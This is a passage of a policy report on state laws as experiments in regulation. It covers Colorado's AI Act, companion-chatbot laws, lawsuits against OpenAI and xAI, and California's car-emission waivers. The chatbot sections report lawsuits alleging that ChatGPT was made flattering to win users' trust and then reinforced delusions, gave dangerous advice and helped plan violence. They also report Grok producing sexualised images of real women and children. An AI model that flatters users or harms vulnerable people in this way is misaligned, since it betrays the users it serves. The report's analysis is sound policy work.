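Crenshaw complained that the attorney general's department had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. McLeer's figures cover only the state's own spending. The complaint is fair, but a reliable estimate would have been hard to make while the definitions were unsettled. Suppose that a yearly impact assessment takes 40 hours at $100 an hour. If 2,000 companies each had one covered system, the total cost would be $8 million a year. If a looser definition of "substantial factor" raised that to 10,000 companies, it would be $40 million. NHTSA could base its estimate of the burden of crash reporting on years of filed reports. Colorado had no such record, so any estimate would have rested on guesses about how many systems the Act covered and how much work each needed.

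Companies also have a reason to overstate the cost of a proposed law. They risk little by doing so, because if the law fails, nobody will find out what it would have cost.

Spending money to fight a law is more informative than complaining about it, since a company would not normally pay for a lawsuit unless it expected to avoid something worse. But the amount spent may be a poor measure of the law's costs in Colorado. If a company expected the Act to cost it $200,000 a year, a $1 million lawsuit would take five years to pay for itself in Colorado alone. If it expected ten other states to copy the Act, the same lawsuit could pay for itself within six months. Because Colorado was first, much of the opposition was probably meant to keep other states from copying the Act.

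Industry's response is better evidence of which duties companies will resist. Between 2024 and 2026, the law lost its yearly assessments, risk programmes and reports to the attorney general, but kept notices, explanations, corrections and human review. The governor's own doubts and the federal lawsuit contributed to these cuts alongside industry pressure. Objections continued after the heaviest duties were gone, and by October Crenshaw was asking the state to trim the rules on explanations and human review.

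### Virginia, Texas and California

Virginia's legislature passed a bill similar to Colorado's law in early 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March. He argued in his veto message that the bill would burden small firms and start-ups without large legal departments, and that existing laws already dealt with discrimination. The first version of a Texas bill also resembled Colorado's law, but the version Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 is far narrower. It forbids companies to develop or use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a difference in results between groups does not by itself prove intent.

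Both states decided months before the Act was due to start, so neither could have learned from its effects. They could see only the arguments about it and the unease within Colorado, and it is hard to say how much these influenced their decisions. Arnold & Porter also count Utah among the states that cut back, because it narrowed its AI disclosure law in 2025.

The choice of standard also affects what evidence a state will get. If the hiring tool that selects women at two thirds of the rate of men were used in New York City, an employer covered by the audit law would have to publish that figure. Under Colorado's 2024 Act, an employer that found the disparity would have had to consider whether it amounted to discrimination and, if so, report it. Texas's AI law does not require an employer to calculate the figure, and an employer may prefer not to know it.

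California, by contrast, adopted detailed rules on automated decisions in 2025. These also take effect on 1 January 2027, so the two states can be compared. Zweifel-Keegan explains that California's rules apply only to larger businesses or those that handle a lot of personal data, and only where software makes a decision without real human involvement. Colorado's law applies to organisations of any size and covers tools that merely guide a person's decision. A lender operating in both states could avoid much of California's regime by giving a trained employee real authority over each case, but Colorado's law would still apply. If lenders add human reviewers only for California, that would be direct evidence of how firms adapt to a legal definition, provided someone asks them about it.

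### Would frontier developers react the same way?

The coalition against Colorado's Act was broad because the Act covered many kinds of business. New York State's frontier law applies only to very large developers, so Youngkin's argument about small firms is a weak objection to it. Opponents of such laws can still argue that they will hurt smaller companies that build on the models, but those companies would have no duties under them.

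What happened to particular duties in Colorado is also a poor guide to frontier regulation. Colorado removed its requirements that companies write a risk programme and report their own failures. California's SB 53 imposes similar requirements on frontier developers, yet it became law only a month after Colorado's special session. The most likely reason is that SB 53 applies to a few large companies that already wrote their own safety policies, so they had less to lose than the thousands of employers and lenders in Colorado who were starting from nothing. Wealthy companies still oppose some rules, however, as the industry's fight against SB 1047 showed.

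SB 53 also left opponents little time. It took effect about three months after the governor signed it, while the Colorado Act's original timetable allowed almost 21 months, long enough for legislators to reopen it in a regular session and a special one. A delay meant to help companies prepare also gives them time to lobby, so a legislature that wants evidence about a rule should probably keep the delay short or start the reporting duties first.

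xAI's two lawsuits suggest what else to watch. A frontier law binds so few companies that a single determined one can put it at risk, and in Colorado only 18 days separated xAI's complaint from the pause. In Minnesota the state opposed xAI's request to block the law on nude images, and the judge refused it in September 2026, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. The two laws raise different legal questions, but Minnesota's attorney general defended his state's law, while Colorado's had already said that his needed fixing.

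## Rules for companion chatbots, which reach general-purpose models directly

Colorado's law would have reached AI companies mainly through the employers and lenders that use their software. Laws on companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend, reach the companies directly because the chatbot is often a frontier model. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT may be using the same model that a programmer uses at work. Evidence from the teenager's conversations would then have to generalize only to other uses of that model, rather than to a different technology.

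The chatbot laws themselves have produced little evidence so far. Most of it comes from lawsuits and from what developers chose to publish.

### The first two laws

New York's law took effect first, on 5 November 2025. It covers AI systems that hold sustained, personalised conversations simulating a human relationship, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI. The statute, New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), also requires them to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and to refer the user to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

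California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), gives operators four main duties:

1. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human.
2. It may not run the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis line. It must publish details of the protocol.
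3. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images.
4. From July 2027 it must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

Anyone whom a violation injures may sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's "social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, not how it is marketed, it probably includes a general-purpose assistant that remembers earlier conversations.

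Some other states have enacted 2026 bills that exempt most of the popular chatbots, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), which also reports that the technology industry heavily influenced many of that year's bills. Laws with such exemptions may yield evidence about small companion apps, but not about the frontier models that most people use.

### Twelve states, then two stricter laws

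*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that 12 states had passed by September. The laws in California, Hawaii and New York were already in force. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington start in 2027. All 12 require disclosure and a crisis protocol, and all but New York's and Rhode Island's add protections for minors.

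The details differ a good deal by state. Oregon requires operators to draw on clinical practice when deciding how to respond to a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Washington requires hourly reminders for minors and a protocol for eating disorders, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Connecticut forbids offering a companion bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions.

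Connecticut's test is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which can have almost any kind of conversation if a user pushes it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a bill with a similar test, AB 1064, in 2025. He feared it might amount to a total ban on minors' use, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026).

In September 2026 Newsom signed a different bill, SB 1119. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. The law resembles a frontier AI law more than a warning requirement (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). From July 2027, before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children, record its results and methods, and reduce the risks it finds. An operator that relies only on public benchmarks must justify running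 no tests of its own. Operators with at least $500 million in revenue need an outside audit by 2029 and another every two years, while smaller ones are exempt until 2032. A negligent violation can cost $5,000 per affected child, and an intentional one $15,000.

Under the text of the California law, an operator faced with a credible and imminent threat of self-harm may either notify a parent whose account it has linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) instead reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat.

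Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but the new duties towards children start on 1 July 2027. This appears to leave six months in which neither set of duties applies, though the general suicide protocol would still apply.

New York went further in October 2026 with a second law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with children, such as claiming to have emotions, using flattery or encouraging secrecy. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that penalties could include shutting down the chatbot, and quotes a policy analyst's concern that several of the categories are vague. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that providers must also check users' ages by more than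 one method and then delete the age data.

### Records that California chose not to collect

The legislature removed reporting duties from both California laws before passing them. The California State Assembly's analysis of a July 2025 draft of SB 243 and the successive digests of Adam's Law collected by CalMatters (2026) show which ones.

| Record | Earlier draft | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
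| SB 243: how often suicidal thoughts arise, and whether the user or the chatbot raised them | Report to the state | Only a count of crisis referrals |
| SB 243: outside audits | Regular, with a public summary | None |
| Adam's Law: full audit reports | All go to the attorney general | Only on request, for cause |
| Adam's Law: attorney general's yearly report on the audits | Public, from 2028 | None |

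A sister bill, AB 2023, would also have let qualified researchers study anonymised audit data, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Under Adam's Law, the public will get only a high-level summary of each audit, which the operator posts itself.

The loss of the first record in the table matters most. Like a count of crash reports, a count of referrals depends on how many cases the company detects. Suppose two chatbots each have 100,000 users who express suicidal thoughts once in a year. If one company detects 90,000 of them and the other 30,000, the more careful company will report three times as many referrals. Readers of the reports won't be able to correct for this, because SB 243 limits the reports to the referral count and a description of the company's protocols, which leaves out the number of users.

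The first referral counts, for 2026, are not due until July 2027, and the legislature replaced part of SB 243 long before then. In January 2026, less than two weeks after the law took effect, industry groups including TechNet opposed an attempt to tighten it, partly because nobody had yet been able to observe how it worked. Their objection was reasonable, but waiting longer would have produced only referral counts.

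Lobbying on Adam's Law went differently from lobbying in Colorado. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar child-safety bill, but in January 2026 the company joined that bill's sponsor, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, in backing a ballot measure, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. By August, OpenAI supported Adam's Law. Gizmodo reports that late amendments narrowed the situations in which families could sue, and that it is unclear whether lobbying by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, played any part. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

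### Enforcement under older laws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, acted before any companion law was in force. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain, among other things, how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry and did not allege wrongdoing. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) lists the FTC's investigation among the pressures that shaped the state bills of 2025.

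The companies' answers to the FTC's orders could be the best evidence outsiders have about how the companies test their chatbots, but the public has to wait for the FTC to publish its findings. The FTC's study of social-media companies began with similar orders in December 2020 and ended with a report in September 2024. At that pace, a chatbot report would appear in 2029, by which time the companies will have replaced the models it describes several times.

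State attorneys general have gone to court instead. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued in their own courts on 14 October. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. OpenAI replied that its age-specific protections lead the industry but that no system is perfect. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

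These eight cases rest on ordinary consumer-protection law. None of the eight states had a companion law in force when it sued, although Idaho's, Iowa's and Nebraska's take effect in 2027. The attorneys general had a recent reason to think the older laws would be enough. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on social media.

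Private lawsuits are more numerous. By September 2026, NPR had counted at least 75 against AI developers over harm from chatbots. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, settled several of them in January 2026, including one by the family of Sewell Setzer III, who died at 14. The Raine family's case against OpenAI is ongoing. So is a case against Google by the family of Jonathan Gavalas, who died at 36 after forming a relationship with its Gemini chatbot.

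A settlement may be the best result for a family, but it ends discovery, when a court can force a company to hand over internal documents. The number of suits is also a poor guide to the number of harms, because a family can sue only if it learns what the chatbot wrote. Juliana Montoya's parents found out after police examined their 13-year-old daughter's phone. Adam's Law should help, since it requires operators to keep, for at least three years, conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it.

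### What developers changed, and what came first

| Change | When | What came first | Whom it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta trains its chatbots to avoid self-harm and romance with teenagers | August 2025 | Bad publicity: a Reuters report two weeks earlier | Teenagers in general |
| OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | September 2025 | A lawsuit: the Raines sued a month earlier | All users |
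| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | November 2025 | Lawsuits, the first in October 2024 | Minors in every state |
| OpenAI starts estimating users' ages from their behaviour | January 2026 | The Raine lawsuit | All countries, with the EU later |
| OpenAI removes its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT | February 2026 | Lawsuits, and publicity about the model's flattery | All users |

No law required any of these changes when the companies made them. SB 243 had already been enacted when Character.AI shut minors out, but it did not require companies to do that. The timing of the changes also does not prove what caused them. OpenAI released the parental controls within five weeks of the lawsuit, so it may already have been working on them, and it said it removed GPT-4o because few people still chose it. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, two months after Florida's suit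 and while the legislature was considering Adam's Law, so either could have prompted it.

The changes also reached users beyond any one state. This helps teenagers in states with no chatbot law, but it makes state laws less useful as experiments. If OpenAI responds to Oregon's rule on repeated suicidal messages by changing ChatGPT everywhere, researchers can't find out whether the rule worked by comparing Oregonians with Idahoans.

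Laws may matter more for keeping safeguards in place than for getting companies to adopt them. When OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o, in August 2025, users complained and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Adam's Law would make it harder for an operator to drop parental controls in the same way, and only a parent could lift a child's default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day.

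### 0.15 percent of 800 million

In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate of how many people bring suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. In a given week, it wrote, about 0.15 percent of active users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time:

$$0.0015 \times 800{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}200{,}000 \text{ people a week}$$

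The same people may return in later weeks, so multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total. The estimate also depends on software that has to find rare cases among millions of ordinary ones. If the software wrongly flagged one user in every 2,000, those errors would account for 400,000 people, a third of the total. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure.

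The figure can serve as a denominator, the number of dangerous conversations in which the model could respond well or badly. It does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. More than one American adult in a hundred makes a suicide plan in a typical year, so a service with 800 million users would receive messages about suicide even if it did no harm.

OpenAI also tested its updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded as the company wanted 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for an earlier version. If it fell short 9 percent of the time with the 1.2 million people, about 108,000 a week would receive a poor response. The true number is probably lower, because OpenAI chose hard cases for the test.

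Denominators of this kind are rare because they require a count of all users and the ability to search their private conversations, and only the developer has both. OpenAI defined the category, ran the detector and decided when to publish, and it can change the definition or stop publishing. Even the outside estimate by Mengesha and colleagues relied partly on OpenAI's statement. SB 243 could have required every operator to report such figures yearly, and its July 2025 draft came close to doing so.

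### Grok and sexualised images

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X had xAI's Grok alter photographs of real women, and sometimes of children, into sexualised images. Such images fall under laws on intimate and child sexual abuse images, a second kind of narrow rule that reaches a frontier developer. Within weeks, California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator Ofcom and the European Commission had opened investigations. After publicity and pressure from regulators, xAI first limited image generation on X to paying customers, then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for anyone. Journalists who tested Grok afterwards could still obtain such images. Outsiders could measure this failure, unlike ChatGPT's, because Grok posted its pictures publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a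 campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The speed of xAI's first restrictions suggests that it could have set some limits before release.

### What the cases show about testing and monitoring

The Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that the company never ended the conversations or alerted anyone. OpenAI has answered that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Both accounts could be true. If they are, the company's monitoring detected the danger but its response was at fault, which would suggest that a developer's monitoring is not a sufficient safeguard by itself.

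Google likewise answered the Gavalas suit by pointing out that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. Such referrals would appear in SB 243's yearly count as successes of the protocol. The chat logs show what happened before and after them, and in that respect are far better evidence than a medical-device report with no date or location. Even a complete log cannot establish how much the chatbot contributed to a death, and courts will have to decide that from evidence about the rest of the person's life.

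The most transferable finding came from OpenAI, which acknowledged on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows longer. A developer that tests a model mainly on single questions would miss this. Adam's Law requires operators to have controls against the erosion of safety measures before they give 16- and 17-year-olds a chatbot that remembers past conversations by default, and it mentions limits on long exchanges as one option. Developers train models to refuse help with weapons in much the same way as they train them to respond to distress, so those refusals also need testing over long conversations. Several developers add separate filters for biological weapons, and those filters may not weaken in the same way.

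OpenAI's figures also show that a frontier developer can search a very large number of private conversations for something very rare. A regulator could ask for similar rates on other subjects, such as how often users seek help with a cyberattack and how often the model gives it, and a developer could hardly object that these rates are impossible to measure.

Chatbot cases arise when someone is hurt and a family, journalist or prosecutor finds out, so they don't cover stolen models, deception during internal use or most of the other risks that frontier laws address. The lawsuits also leave out conversations that went well, including any in which a chatbot persuaded someone to call for help. A court can therefore decide whether OpenAI failed Adam Raine, but not whether ChatGPT does more harm than good to people in his position.

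## Car emissions: how a California rule became a national one

Today's AI laws are too new to show whether the federal government makes good use of what a state has learned, but limits on car exhaust go back about sixty years. California set the first ones, federal officials adopted them for the whole country within a few years, and Congress then barred every state except California from setting its own. Much of what went into the federal rules came from California's experience, but Congress acted when it did largely because carmakers feared a different rule in each state.

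### Los Angeles smog

Los Angeles grew quickly during and after the Second World War, and a brown smog that stung the eyes settled over it. Arie Haagen-Smit, a researcher at the California Institute of Technology, traced the chemistry that produces ozone, the main ingredient of smog, and identified cars as a major source of the smog (National Research Council, *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions*, 2006).

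Kenneth Hahn, an elected Los Angeles County official, began writing to the heads of the big carmakers in 1953, asking them to install pollution controls at the factory. Hahn (1965) told President Johnson that after twelve years of letters every company had refused. The county's lawyers had advised that a rule requiring the controls would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until somebody had perfected a device and put it on the market. The carmakers were best placed to develop that device, so they could delay a rule by not developing it.

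California's legislature found a way around this. A 1959 law required the state's health department to set emission limits, and that December the department issued the first, for hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) and carbon monoxide. A new state board then wrote a test procedure and certified devices that passed. Kennedy and Weekes explain in *Control of Automobile Emissions* that devices became compulsory only after the board had certified two of them. The state's attorney general thought this condition would encourage research, since 44 devices were in development. Critics replied that nobody would have held back the polio vaccine until a rival appeared. The legislature later accepted a single certified device if it cost no more than $65, needed no more than $15 of maintenance a year, and lasted 50,000 miles, and if its maker licensed it to competitors.

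### What the first devices proved

The first control was a hose and valve that returned gases leaking from the engine's crankcase to the cylinders, where they burned. Carmakers fitted it to new cars sold in California. They then made it standard on all their 1963 models after a member of President Kennedy's cabinet threatened a federal law, according to Time's *Autos*.

Controlling the exhaust itself was harder. California required approved exhaust controls on new cars from the 1966 model year. Time reported that four companies outside the car industry spent about $20 million developing devices, and that the state approved all of them. The carmakers then met the deadline with their own systems. The Justice Department later sued the carmakers, alleging that executives had lied when they called it "technologically impossible" to fit exhaust controls to all 1966 models. It also alleged that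 they had given way only because outsiders had built similar devices. The order of events is consistent with these allegations.

By 1965 California had shown that exhaust controls could be built and had a way to test them. It had learned less about their cost, since the $65 figure was a legal ceiling rather than a measurement. Forty years later, the National Research Council still found the costs and benefits of California's separate standards difficult to quantify. Some costs appeared only after people had driven the cars. Many controls on 1968 to 1974 models made the cars drive worse and use more fuel, which led owners to tamper with the controls. Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*, a history of the early rules, concludes that California's programme had many problems and achieved less than its supporters had hoped.

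### Industry changes sides

Carmakers opposed California's limits until they became law. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the industry then argued that California was a special case that neither other states nor the federal government needed to follow. A few years later New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering limits of their own, and the industry asked for a national standard.

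The change makes sense given the cost of designing a car. Suppose a separate version costs $10 million to engineer and test. If a carmaker sells 200,000 cars a year in California, that adds $50 to each car in the first year. If it sells 4,000 in Delaware, the same work adds $2,500. So a carmaker could accept a separate rule in California, but not one in every small state.

Congress held hearings on a federal bill in April 1965. James Quigley, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, at first called the proposed controls premature, according to the University of Delaware Library's *Air Pollution Solid Waste*. A California pollution officer protested, and three days after first testifying, Quigley supported the bill's aims. He wrote back to Hahn that the carmakers' announced plans to comply with California's law were evidence that controls were technically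 possible. His department was also arranging to have the same controls fitted to 1966 cars that the federal government was buying, so it could study them in different climates.

Congress passed the law that October, giving the department power to set national limits. The first ones applied to 1968 models and largely copied California's:

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
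| Car without controls | 8.7 | 90 |
| California, 1966 models | 4.3 | 44 |
| Federal, 1968 models | 4.1 | 34 |

The 1965 act did not say whether states could still set their own limits. In 1967 the carmakers, the department and both houses of Congress agreed that states should not, and Congress preempted state standards for new cars.

### The waiver

California's members of Congress won an exception for their state. Under the 1967 act, California can ask the federal government for a waiver to enforce its own standard despite the preemption. The original draft would have required California to prove that it needed stricter limits. Kennedy and Weekes, who were lawyers for Los Angeles County, describe "a long and bitter battle" to change this, after which the government had to grant a waiver unless it found a legal reason to refuse. The act gives the exception, without naming California, to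 any state that had adopted its own standards before 30 March 1966, and only California had done so.

Senator George Murphy of California told his colleagues that his state would "act as a testing agent" and that the whole country would benefit from the research. The federal government granted the first waiver in July 1968. It has since granted more than 100 and refused only one outright, according to *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Its decisions have often been slow. In August 1990, California applied for a waiver for its rules requiring on-board diagnostics, computers that warn drivers when an emission control fails. It received the waiver in October 1996, after the rules had taken effect.

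In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's car emission standards. A state needs no federal approval, but its standards must be identical to California's, and it must give carmakers two years' notice. Many states were missing federal air-quality deadlines and wanted cleaner cars. Carmakers would have to build cars for California anyway, so Congress reasoned that selling them elsewhere should not be too great a burden. In 1990 it forbade states from doing anything that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the California and federal versions. New York and Massachusetts were the first to adopt California's standards under this law, in the early 1990s. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of them, and the states following them accounted for 39.7 percent of new registrations of cars and light trucks.

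### What federal regulators copied

The National Research Council compared the two sets of rules over forty years. Some of its comparisons are below.

| California requirement | California model year | Federal model year |
|---|---|---|
| Crankcase controls | 1963 | 1968 |
| Limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide | 1966 | 1968 |
| Limits on fuel evaporation | 1970 | 1971 |
| Nitrogen oxides at 2.0 grams per mile | 1974 | 1977 |
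| Second generation of on-board diagnostics | 1994 | 1996 |
| Quota of zero-emission cars | Set in 1990, later relaxed | Not adopted |

The quota in the last row is as informative as the other entries. It was meant to bring battery-powered cars into general use, but buyers showed little interest. California reviewed the rule every two years and loosened it, and the rule applied in other states only if they had copied it. The National Research Council counts the original quota as a failure, and argues that one advantage of letting states experiment is that failures stay within a limited area. Work on the early electric cars also helped engineers develop hybrids.

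The federal government sometimes acted before California, and it usually led on diesel lorries. In 1970 Congress ordered cuts of 90 percent in the main exhaust pollutants by the middle of the decade, although nobody knew how carmakers would achieve them. The deadlines slipped, but carmakers introduced catalytic converters in 1975 and a better type in 1981. By 2004 a new car that worked properly emitted 95 to 99 percent less pollution per mile than a 1967 model, and both governments deserve some of the credit.

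Congress commissioned the National Research Council's review at the urging of Senator Kit Bond of Missouri, a critic of California's rules. He said they were driving a maker of lawn-mower engines to threaten to move 22,000 jobs overseas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Challenge to State's Clean-Air Rules Rebuffed*. The panel found that California's programme had been good for air quality overall and recommended that the state continue in its role. It made no findings on the greenhouse-gas limits that California was adopting at the time.

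### Did Congress copy results or fear many rules?

In its 1965 report, a Senate committee saw no reason why the whole country should not benefit from emission controls, since manufacturers could clearly build them. It also warned that different standards in each state could end in "chaos" for manufacturers, dealers and drivers.

When Congress passed the act on 20 October 1965, it had proof that California's exhaust limits were feasible but little evidence that they worked. Lawmakers knew that several devices had passed California's test and that the carmakers planned to comply. But the first cars built to the limits were just reaching dealers, so lawmakers could not know how the controls would perform after a few years on the road. The controls later proved disappointing.

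California's results had even less influence on preemption in 1967. Nothing learned in California showed that New York should not write its own limits. The House committee argued that carmakers plan production far in advance and need clear and consistent rules. The later borrowings in the table are better evidence of learning, because regulators had one to three years to see how California's cars performed. Even then, regulators probably borrowed the rules partly because carmakers had already paid to design the equipment and so had less reason to object.

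Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, explains the federal pollution laws of that era differently. He argues that older industrial states were already moving towards regulation and gained an advantage by imposing minimum standards on less developed rivals. This explanation seems to fit factories better than cars. Carmakers sell in every state wherever their factories are, so a national limit on exhaust does little to stop a factory from moving to a state with looser rules.

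### Food labels, electricity and airlines

Food labelling shows the same fear of many different state rules, but much less learning from the states. Congress passed a national nutrition labelling law in 1990, after many states had considered their own bills. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that the Bush administration at first doubted the need for preemption, while state leaders feared weak federal rules. The prospect of state laws was enough to bring about a compromise, a strict federal standard that states could enforce but not change.

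Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food had been in force for less than a month when a federal law replaced it in 2016. That was far too short a time to learn whether the labels informed shoppers or only frightened them. No other state had such a law in force, but Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect if enough other states passed similar ones, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. Congress was responding to the prospect of more such laws and to a broad expert view that the foods posed no additional risk.

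The federal government began regulating electricity because the states' authority to do so was limited. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes how cities regulated the first power companies, which could not send current more than a few miles. States began taking over in 1907 as the networks grew. When power began to cross state borders, courts ruled that states could not regulate those sales, and in 1935 Congress put a federal commission in charge of them. States kept control of sales to households.

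Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress normally replaces the state rules it removes, and they conclude from such cases that it does not settle the division of authority all at once. They think federal action is most likely when state laws have begun to conflict but are not yet entrenched, and when industry fears additional state laws more than a single federal one. Bullock takes a similar view and claims that no important technology has ever had its regulation divided in any other way. He admits that Congress does not always replace the state rules it removes. In 1978 it stopped states from regulating airlines' fares, routes and services while cutting back its own rules on them. But by then it had decades of experience with air travel, and it left most state aviation law alone.

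Both works take a position in the current dispute over AI preemption, and neither counts cases systematically. They describe well-known technologies on which Congress eventually acted, so they cannot show how often state experiments led to nothing. Still, the pattern is clear enough that the recent treatment of California's waivers stands out as an exception.

### Congress cancels three waivers

The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel an agency's new rules by a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. In February 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which now decides on California's waivers, sent Congress three of them as though they were rules. They covered cleaner lorries, lower nitrogen oxides from heavy engines, and a ban on new petrol-only cars from 2035. According to the states' complaint, summarised in the Climate Litigation Database's *California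 v. United States*, Congress's audit office and the Senate's adviser on procedure had both concluded that the act did not apply to the waivers.

The Senate voted 51 to 44 in May to cancel the waiver for cars (Streetsblog, *See You in Court*, 2025). President Trump signed all three cancellations on 12 June, and California and ten other states sued the same day. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge said some of their claims faced "a significant challenge" (Atkins, *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says*, 2026). He also saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted (Vadum, *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*, 2026). The case is still pending.

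The EPA sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026 and two in July. California sued over the first four, and on 2 September a judge in Washington found that the EPA had probably acted unlawfully and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds while the case continues (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit*, 2026). The Senate did not vote in September as expected and has in effect run out of time, and on 4 November senior Republican senators asked an appeals court to overturn the judge's ruling (Shepardson, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*, 2026).

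In 1967 Congress removed state limits when federal ones were already in place, but in 2025 it cancelled California's requirement to sell electric cars without putting a federal equivalent in its place. The carmakers had also changed their position again. Toyota, General Motors and others lobbied for relief from the separate California standard that their industry had followed for more than half a century. By then that standard could cover well over a third of the market, and it required a different kind of car instead of an extra part on the old one.

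### Why exhaust was easy to learn from

Several of the problems in the AI records do not arise with exhaust. A limit in grams per mile has its denominator built in. Attribution is simple, because the test measures what leaves that car's tailpipe. Nor does anyone have to wait for an injury, because regulators test cars before and after sale. As the National Research Council describes the process, it works as follows:

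1. The manufacturer estimates how much the emission controls will deteriorate over the car's useful life, which was 120,000 miles in 2006.
2. It runs a prototype from each group of similar cars through a standard test and submits the results every year.
3. The regulator certifies the cars for sale.
4. The manufacturer and the regulators test used cars, and the regulators can order a recall if a model fails.

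California also had a permanent agency, the Air Resources Board, whose engineers could test new equipment and revise rules that didn't work. Its 2004–05 budget was $130 million. Colorado, by contrast, expected to spend about two days of staff time a week on its AI law.

Much of this has no counterpart for frontier models. Nobody has a unit like grams per mile for the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon. Carmakers could sell one version in California and another elsewhere, which let regulators compare the two, while chatbot developers have mostly changed their products everywhere at once. The outside firms that disproved the carmakers' claims could buy a car and attach a device to it, but an outside firm cannot modify most frontier models in the same way unless the developer gives it access.

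The evidence that persuaded Congress in 1965 is easier to reproduce. It showed that companies could do what they had called impossible, and it existed because one state had set a requirement, a test and a deadline. If a state required frontier developers to run a particular safety test on every new model, and they did so, no developer could credibly tell another government that the test was impractical. It would take longer to find out whether the test made anyone safer, as it did with the first exhaust controls.

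## Data-breach notification: fifty state laws and no federal one

California created a duty to tell people when someone steals their personal data, and the other 49 states copied it in different years and with different wording. Congress has not passed a national version in more than twenty years, though it passed a national law on car exhaust six years after California's first. Researchers have compared the results of the state notification laws since 2008 and still disagree about whether they work.

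### From one state to fifty

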